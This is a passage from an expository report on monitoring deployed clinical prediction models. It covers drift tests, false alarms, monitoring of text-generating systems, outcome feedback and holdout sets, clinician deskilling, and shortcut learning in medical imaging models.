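The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened. This score is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. The internal measures did no better than a simple guess based on the average worsening in other tests. But one internal measure was the best guide to losses in AUC, so the choice of monitor depends on which kind of failure a hospital most wants to catch. Both models had failed the minimum standard of accuracy the team set beforehand, so it is unclear whether the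 ranking would be the same for good models.

### Estimating performance without labels

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, a hospital can use them to estimate the model's performance before any labels arrive. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. The flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 30%, and the other 900 average 1%. The hospital can expect about 30 sick patients among those flagged and 9 among the rest. The estimated positive predictive value is 30%, and the estimated sensitivity is 30 out of 39, or 77%.

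This works if only the patient mix has changed and the probabilities are still right for each kind of patient, but it fails if calibration has drifted. Suppose a new vaccine halves everyone's risk but the model's predictions stay the same. Only 15 of the 100 flagged patients are now sick, so the actual positive predictive value is 15%, while the estimate is still 30%. Solozobov calls this circular, because the method becomes less reliable just when monitoring is most needed.

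Calibration can drift even if a model continues to rank patients well. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury, in which the models' ability to rank patients stayed stable over nine years but their calibration got worse. A hospital that estimates a model's performance without labels therefore needs regular samples of real labels to check calibration. If the model's score is not a probability, as with Epic's sepsis score, the hospital would also have to convert the score into a risk before it could use the method.

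### Formal tests and false alarms

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring is too often sporadic and informal. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their proposal is to treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates:

1. Test whether the inputs, the frequency of the disease or the link between them has changed since deployment.
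2. If so, test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance on clinical grounds, or below a fixed minimum.
3. If it has, find out which patients are most affected, and collect labels from them to repair the model.

The margin in step 2 separates clinically important declines from trivial ones. With enough data, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5% would be statistically significant but might not justify action. Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular kinds of patient.

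The proposal still requires labels. Even in step 1, a hospital needs them to test whether the link between signs and disease has changed, so one that tested only the inputs to save money would miss the decline that Lafrance and colleagues simulated. The tests also assume that patients within each period are independent of one another, which is doubtful during an outbreak or when the same patient appears several times. Dolin and colleagues leave several topics to future work, including the causes of failures, patterns over time and systems that generate text. They also recommend tracking patient outcomes, but their framework doesn't cover this.

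Known error rates are most useful when a hospital watches many things at once. If it tests 10 measures in 12 patient groups every month at the 5% level, it can expect six false alarms a month even if the system hasn't changed. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. But *TRIAGE* warns that stable averages can conceal drift in vulnerable groups, so watching only the overall figures isn't safe either.

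One remedy is to divide the 5% by the 120 tests, which leaves about 0.04% for each. This limits false alarms, but detecting the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% then takes about 180 cases instead of 69, or a year and a half at 10 cases a month. Dolin and colleagues mention methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict and detects real problems sooner. A hospital can also apply strict rules to the few measures it would act on and treat the rest as clues to follow up.

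Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does in trials, so weekly checks need a method designed for continuous monitoring, such as a CUSUM chart with a known false alarm rate.

### Systems that generate text

Text-generating systems are harder to monitor because two differently worded answers may be equally good, and the same question can produce different answers on the same day. Many clinical products also rely on another company's model, as the AI Consult tool in Kenya relied on OpenAI's. The model's developer may update it without telling the hospital or even the firm that sold the product.

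An update, random variation or both could explain why GPT-4 gave different answers to a quarter of the radiology examination questions. Asking each question several times on each occasion would have helped to separate these explanations.

A hospital can check for drift by rerunning a fixed set of test cases every week and after every announced update. Suppose clinicians agree on the right advice for 200 cases. After an update, 12 answers change from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the update made no difference to quality, 12 or more of the 16 changes would be for the worse only about 4% of the time. The hospital gets the result the same day, without waiting for new patients or diagnoses.

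Fixed cases cannot show whether patients have changed or staff have started to phrase questions differently. The hospital should keep the cases private so that they don't end up in a model's training data. It should also revise the expected answers when guidelines change, because otherwise a model that still gives the old advice could keep passing.

Experts therefore also need to review a random sample of real answers, preferably without knowing which version of the model produced them. They can rate whether each answer was correct, whether it left out anything important and whether following it could have caused harm. The ratings can go on a control chart like any other error rate. Even if experts find no dangerous answers among 300, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Reviewing extra answers about urgent symptoms would find serious errors sooner, but the hospital should report those results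 separately because the extra answers are not a random sample.

Some properties of the answers are simple enough to measure automatically, such as the share that recommend emergency care. A sudden jump would be a reason to rerun the fixed cases and bring forward the next expert review.

Neither kind of check is much use if nobody knows which model produced an answer. The hospital should log the exact model version, the date, the instructions given to the model, any documents it retrieved and the full answer. If the supplier offers dated versions, the hospital can stay with one until it has tested the next. If not, it could ask for a contract clause requiring advance notice of updates, though it would still need to rerun the fixed cases to catch unannounced changes.

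### Responding to an alarm

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends combining preventive, pre-emptive, responsive and reactive approaches to maintenance. That includes deciding before the first alarm how to respond. The first step after an alarm is usually to check the data and the version log. If a laboratory has changed its units, correcting the data feed will solve the problem, whereas retraining the model on the faulty data could make it worse.

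If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, the hospital can recalibrate it. Suppose the share of patients with sepsis has risen from 10% to 20%, and septic patients have the same signs as before. The odds of sepsis have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, so the hospital should multiply each patient's predicted odds by 2.25. A predicted risk of 20% then becomes 36%. If the link between signs and disease has changed, this formula no longer applies, and the hospital needs recent labels to work out the correction.

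Moving the cut-off is quicker still, and can be enough when new equipment has shifted all the scores up or down, as happened with the hip fracture model at Stanford. But if the model has become worse at ranking patients, lowering the cut-off can restore sensitivity only by flagging more people without the condition.

In that case the model needs retraining, which takes many more labels. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining their mortality model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Retraining on the latest 60 days of data worked best. They report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is implausible because it would mean the unchanged model's AUC was at most 0.56, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

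Retraining has risks too. A model that learns from recent patients may get worse at recognising rare conditions that appeared only in the older data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Recent labels may also reflect treatment that the model prompted. A retrained model is a new model, so the hospital should test it silently alongside the old one before switching. The change may also need a regulator's approval.

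A hospital should suspend the model when errors could seriously harm patients and nobody can quickly find the cause. Waiting for 69 confirmed cases would be hard to defend if the first ten included five missed cancers. At 90% sensitivity, the chance of five or more misses in ten cases is about 1 in 600. The hospital could go back to an earlier version if the supplier has kept one, but this will help only if the update caused the problem.

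## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that later serves as its label, an effect called outcome feedback. When a hospital records far fewer complications than its model predicted, staff may have prevented the rest by acting on the predictions, though the hospital will usually suspect the model. Outcome feedback can make a useful model look bad in this way, and it can also make a harmful model look good.

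### A useful model that looks wrong

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients, meaning that about 400 of them would have it under usual care. The model's alert prompts a treatment that halves the risk, so only about 200 have the complication. A calibration check compares the predicted 40% with the observed 20%, and the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two.

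Other measures get worse too. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 5% risk for another 9,000 patients at the hospital, who get no extra treatment.

| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 1,000 flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Complications among the other 9,000 | 450 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 31% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

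All three accuracy figures fell because 200 patients avoided the complication. A control chart would flag the drop, and a hospital that had agreed to switch the model off below some minimum performance might do so.

Retraining could be just as harmful. In the new records, these patients have a 20% risk, and a model that doesn't account for the treatment will predict that risk. If the hospital's cut-off is 30%, the alerts stop, so the treatment does too, and complications go back up to 400. The next round of retraining would restore the 40% estimate, so the hospital could alternate between treating and not treating these patients.

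*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) assumes that doctors read a score as the patient's risk under typical care that no model has influenced. Once doctors start using a score, hospital records no longer describe that kind of care. A new version of EuroSCORE2, a heart risk score, would be trained on data from patients whose doctors had already seen the old score and perhaps acted on it.

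### A harmful model that looks accurate

Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true, when doctors reserve treatment for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

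In a hypothetical example of what happens to the AUC, 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 1,000 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 600 | 600 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 400 | 250 |
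| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The new policy causes 150 additional deaths within six months, and the model distinguishes patients who survive from those who die more accurately than before. The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognosis this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

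van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen, under assumptions that keep the mathematics simple:

- Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- The model divides patients into two groups by a feature that doctors had ignored, and only one group now gets the treatment.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

If the treatment harms neither group and doctors give it to the patients with the better predicted outcome, the AUC will always stay the same or rise. Whether patients gain or lose depends on what doctors did before they had the predictions.

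| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the complication alert in the last. The conditions don't include the model's AUC on old records, so an excellent external validation doesn't rule out harm. When the team ran calculations with a range of plausible values, they found harmful models with a rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

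A second result is that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on it, acting on it changed no outcomes. Either each group got the same treatment as before, or the change in treatment made no difference. The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, though it might still save staff time.

A calibration check would therefore have revealed a problem with the radiotherapy model, which predicted 40% survival for a group in which 25% survived. But the hospital could not have identified the cause from that gap alone, because sicker patients or worse nursing could also produce it.

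Real clinics rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models use many features, so the table is a rough guide at best. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging models that were already deployed without a proper evaluation. For a new model, they recommend a trial that gives only some caregivers access to it.

They also suggest that poor results, such as those of the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan, could be due to a benefit to patients. This is possible in principle, but the effect would have to be very large. Feedback could have halved that model's positive predictive value only if its alerts had prevented 843 cases of sepsis, as many as still occurred among the flagged patients.

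A prediction can block learning even when it changes no outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction did no harm, but no one can tell this from the record, because it would look the same if treatment could have saved the patient.

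*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, and this rules out people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's own records will never show the improvement, because none of these patients receives ECMO.

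### Retraining in intensive care

Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine and his colleagues simulated what happens when hospitals deploy models and then learn from the resulting records. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results.

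| Scenario | Decline |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

A model with a specificity of 80% raises false alarms for 20% of survivors. The relative losses in specificity in the first row would raise that share to about 27% for a 9% loss and about 51% for a 39% loss.

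The second scenario is the most awkward for hospitals because the problem comes from the older model, and the new one has never influenced anyone's care. Acting on the older model's predictions to prevent kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. The records then contain patients who looked very ill but survived for reasons the new model may not pick up. A hospital with a dozen models would have to track which ones had affected each patient.

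These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the team's assumptions about how staff respond and how well treatment works. They show that a serious decline is possible, but not that one has occurred in any hospital. They are also consistent with the Toronto finding that retraining helps after a shift, because retraining is sensible when patients have changed for outside reasons but risky when the model's own success has changed the records. According to HealthDay (2023), the team concluded that no single way of updating models preserved performance in every case.

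Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital beforehand, and they advise hospitals to record which patients' care a prediction influenced. Most proposed remedies need that record, but it is often hard to get. Most British healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure for it, according to *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*.

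### Patients whom nobody checks

In the cases so far, a prediction changed what happened to the patient. It can also change whether anyone finds out if the prediction was right. Patients whom a system flags usually go on to a definitive test, such as a biopsy, while those it clears often go home, so the cases it missed among them are never counted. Statisticians call this verification bias. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces its description back to 1983.

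Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a system flags 120 of them along with 980 healthy people. Its true sensitivity is 60%. Everyone it flags gets the definitive test, and staff choose at random which of the 8,900 cleared patients get it too. The measured sensitivity depends on how many they choose.

| Share of cleared patients tested | Missed cases found | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
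| 100% | 80 | 60% |
| 50% | 40 | 75% |
| 10% | 8 | 94% |
| 5% | 4 | 97% |

If staff come to trust the system and test fewer of the patients it clears, its measured sensitivity will rise from year to year even if the software does not improve.

The hospital can solve this problem by testing a random sample of the patients the system cleared. If it tests 10% of them and finds 8 cases, it can estimate that the system missed 80 and arrive at the correct sensitivity of 60%. But this requires testing 890 people, and because the estimate is based on only 8 cases, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 43% to 78%. The hospital could test a larger share of the patients who scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more likely, as long as it knows each patient's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

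Multiplying by ten works only if the patients tested are chosen at random. If doctors choose the 890 because they look unwell, they may find 40 of the missed cases. Multiplying by ten would then give an estimate of 400 missed cases, twice the number of sick patients.

Random testing is easy to justify when it only takes a blood test. When it takes a riskier test, such as a biopsy, it is hard to justify, and the hospital can instead wait to see who falls ill, as screening programmes do when they count interval cancers. But waiting takes longer and misses disease that has not yet caused symptoms.

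### Withholding the output

The most direct remedy for outcome feedback is to hide the output for a random group of patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call this group a holdout set. Its members get usual care without the score, so their records show the risk the model is supposed to predict. The hospital can then retrain the model on these patients alone, and compare them with everyone else to see whether the alert still helps.

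In the first example, treatment prompted by the alert cut the risk from 40% to 20%, so each patient in the holdout set faces a risk 20 percentage points higher.

| High-risk patients in the holdout set | Extra complications | 95% confidence interval for the 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 80 | 35% to 45% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients and causes four times as many extra complications. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues weigh this harm against the harm to future patients from a badly updated score, and work out when there is a best size for the holdout set. They illustrate the method with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. They call a holdout set a "safe" way to update a model. That is a fair description of the update, but if the score works, withholding it puts the patients in the set at greater risk.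 Since precision depends on the number of patients held out, not the fraction, several hospitals using the same model could pool their holdout sets and each withhold the output from a smaller fraction of patients.

### Scoring only what happened before anyone could act

A hospital doesn't need to withhold anything if the outcome exists before staff respond. For example, treatment after a scan doesn't change whether the scan showed a fracture. The main worry with such systems is that staff will check the outcome in only some patients.

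Predictions of future events are harder to judge. If a deterioration alert usually brings a doctor within an hour, only events before she arrives are unaffected by her care, and there may be very few of them. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days has no such period, because staff can arrange extra care before the patient leaves.

Some studies of Epic's sepsis models counted only scores from before clinicians acted, but this did not remove outcome feedback. Clinicians then treated the patients, and treatment may have prevented some of the organ failure that defines sepsis.

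### Modelling the treatment

If a hospital records which treatment each patient received, it can try to estimate what would have happened under a different one. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission, where the doctor either arranges a follow-up appointment within five days or arranges none. When doctors arrange follow-up mainly for patients with high scores, simply counting readmissions makes the model's positive predictions look less accurate than they are and its negative predictions look more accurate than they are.

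One correction is to give more weight to untreated patients of the kinds that staff usually treat. Suppose the 1,000 patients with an average risk of 40% consist of 500 frail patients with a 50% risk and 500 robust patients with a 30% risk. Staff treat 90% of the frail patients and half of the robust ones.

| | Left untreated | Events | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 50 | 25 | 10 | 250 |
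| Robust | 250 | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | | 400 |

The raw rate among untreated patients is 33%, which is too low because most of them are robust. Weighting corrects it to 400 in 1,000, or 40%.

The method fails if staff treat every frail patient, because no untreated frail patients are left to weight. Feng and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate. The method also fails if doctors choose whom to treat by something that isn't in the record, such as how ill a patient looks, and nobody can check for this using the data. Randomizing treatment removes the second problem, and it also removes the first if every patient has some chance of each option. But it goes further than hiding a score, because chance decides the treatment itself.

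Another approach is to have the model predict two risks for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. In the first example it would give 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and the 200 complications among treated patients would match its prediction. To build such a model, developers need either large randomised trials of the treatment or records that contain everything relevant to the doctors' choices.

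Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring methods, plus a naive one that ignored the treatment, in 12 simulated situations where the model suddenly got worse. The naive method was the fastest to detect the decline when risk had changed for all patients, but partly because the measured predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. In other situations it was among the slowest.

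The best-performing method checked whether the predicted risks, with and without follow-up, were too extreme in any group of patients. It did about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data, which is encouraging for hospitals that can't randomise. But the records were simulated and satisfied the assumption that nothing outside them had influenced the doctors. An alarm from this method is also harder to interpret, because it may come from a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated.

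Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used simulations to investigate how over-trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If staff treat nearly everyone the model flags, there are few untreated high-risk patients whose outcomes could show whether the flags are still right.

A cruder option is to give outcomes less weight in retraining if an earlier prediction influenced them, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests for decisions to stop treatment. That reduces the feedback, but the remaining patients are not a random sample. Doctors who keep treating despite a prediction that the patient won't recover probably have a reason to think that patient will do better than most.

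### When withholding is ethical

Withholding a system's predictions is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the system helps. This is the normal situation, since very few devices cleared by American regulators have evidence on patient outcomes. Patients in the holdout set still get usual care, and they may do better than patients treated with the system's predictions.

Withholding alerts from some patients is much harder to defend after a good trial has shown a benefit. Going by the Taiwanese result, withholding the electrocardiogram alert from 1,000 patients might lead to seven more deaths. A hospital could reasonably refuse to do this, and instead use causal methods or keep the original model without retraining it.

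The comparison should include the harm that a holdout set prevents. In the first example, retraining on distorted records led to 200 extra complications, while a holdout set of 100 patients caused 20. This is a good argument for the holdout set if the hospital would otherwise have retrained on those records, but a safer alternative would weaken it.

Hospitals can reduce the harm from withholding scores by always showing the very highest ones, but they then learn nothing about those patients. They can also limit how long they withhold scores and set a stopping rule in advance.

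In a Polish trial of colonoscopy software, a machine switched the AI on or off according to the date, and researchers did not ask patients for consent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) explain that consent was waived because the device was approved and minimally invasive, the trial aimed to improve a screening service, and colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine. A waiver would be harder to justify for an alert that might prevent deaths.

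### Clinicians who have grown used to the system

A holdout set may not show what care would be like without the system, because the doctors who treat its patients also use the system on everyone else and may no longer work as they did before it was introduced.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a change at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. They compared adenoma detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI during the three months before and the three months after its introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system in place. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

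| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The team suggests that doctors who come to rely on the software become less focused and feel less responsible when it is off. Two laboratory studies cited in the paper are consistent with this. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI help, and in the other, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI help.

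If the fall is real, it makes the colonoscopy trials harder to interpret. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had the software. After they had it, the rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so someone who saw only the later months would conclude that AI raised detection. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in published trials may come from control groups whose doctors had got used to AI. That would not apply to trials whose control doctors had never used it.

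However, the study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The days with AI were chosen at random, but the patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, particularly as the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame.

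Some details of the results also call for caution. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. The paper argues that outside trends are an unlikely cause because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months, but the same reasoning makes it surprising that they would lose skill so quickly. A lapse of attention on days without AI seems more plausible than a loss of ability, and might be easier to reverse.

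Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. As a simpler check, a hospital can record each doctor's detection rate before installing such a system, then measure it again on random days without AI. If the Polish result holds up, a hospital that suspends its software should not expect its doctors to return immediately to their earlier detection rates.

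## Failures that good outcome figures can hide

Even when nothing distorts a system's results, they describe only the patients and conditions in the test. A system can do well there by relying on a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no stable medical link to it. It may fail wherever that correlation doesn't hold. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who trained models and then probed them, mainly between 2015 and 2021. Their experiments show what can go wrong despite good figures, but not how often it happens in today's products.

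### Recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was recorded for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others. The difference was partly due to Mount Sinai's labels, which counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

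The team trained a model on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new ones.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. In nearly three quarters of these pairs in the combined data, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs, which is why the combined AUC is higher than either hospital's own. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

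A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The images therefore contained information about where they were taken, but the pneumonia model may not have used it. To test whether it did, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

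| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model's results at the hospitals that supplied its training data improved as a patient's hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether performance in Indiana fell, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

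Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

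### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Many early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of this problem. Their developers took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources identified the disease perfectly. The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) calls this worst-case confounding and explains that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

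DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. They used 408 positive images, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

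Heat maps suggested that the models relied partly on the markers that show the patient's left or right side, so the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In the positive image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280, enough to turn a prediction of 90% into one of about 3%. In the negative image, the odds rose about a millionfold. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image also raised the odds sharply.

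Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in men than women at both hospitals, a model that recognises sex will keep some of its accuracy without detecting any disease. The team concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. That estimate is rough, because nobody measured how much of the half that remained at new hospitals came from shortcuts.

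These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Diagnostic Imaging (*Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI*) that they were unlikely to have reached clinics, where staff mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image. If such a network can distinguish positive cases from negative ones, that property is a potential shortcut. In the paper's tests, sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

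A clean result applies only to the properties tested and the particular combination of images. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive images from BIMCV, one of the three clean collections, and the negative ones from another collection in the same region. Models trained on that combination still did badly elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts also affect diseases other than COVID-19 and various model designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

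### Asthma as a sign of low risk

A model can also learn a pattern that is true of its training data but dangerous to act on. In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method, trained on the same kind of data, produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

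*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), explained why a model had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals sent these patients home because the model rated them low risk, they would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

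Testing the model on past patients would not expose this danger, because those patients had received the intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that predicting low risk for asthma patients raises a model's accuracy on the test set. External validation would not help either if other hospitals treated asthma patients the same way.

Even a randomised trial could miss the harm. Suppose 1,000 patients are treated according to the model and 1,000 receive usual care, with 50 asthma patients in each group. If 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die when sent home, the model causes seven or eight extra deaths. About 11% of the patients in the project's data died, so we would expect roughly 109 deaths in each group without this harm. Chance alone would produce a difference larger than eight more often than not. If the model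 helped other patients, the trial might even favour it. Comparing only the asthma patients would be more likely to reveal the harm, but someone would need a reason to plan that comparison.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. The team inferred the flaw from the readable rules, and no one observed it in the networks.

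Later work supported the worry. Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the project to train a more flexible model that shows how each feature changes the predicted risk. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the team suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk, Caruana says that the 1990s rules had not revealed the chest pain pattern. A readable model can therefore miss dangerous patterns that a more complex model has learned.

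The newer model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to interpret. Users of the newer model can also delete or redraw the asthma effect, but deleting it only gives asthma patients the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma. The records can't show how much higher the asthma patients' risk would be at home, because hospitals rarely left them untreated.

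### Equal scores and different behaviour

In the pneumonia X-ray study, recognising the hospital improved the test score, so training favoured the shortcut. Sometimes a model that relies on a shortcut scores the same as one that doesn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test.

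Suppose every sick patient in the data has both a shadow on the lung and a fast pulse, and no healthy patient has either. A model that uses only the shadow and one that uses only the pulse will both get perfect scores on this data, but they will disagree about any patient who has just one of the two signs. Nothing in the data shows which model to choose, so which one training produces may depend on the random numbers it starts from.

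D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUCs on the standard test, but their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera they had not seen. The smaller number of images from that camera was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

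The evidence from skin images was weaker. The accuracy of ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain most of this variation, except perhaps in one of the darker skin types.

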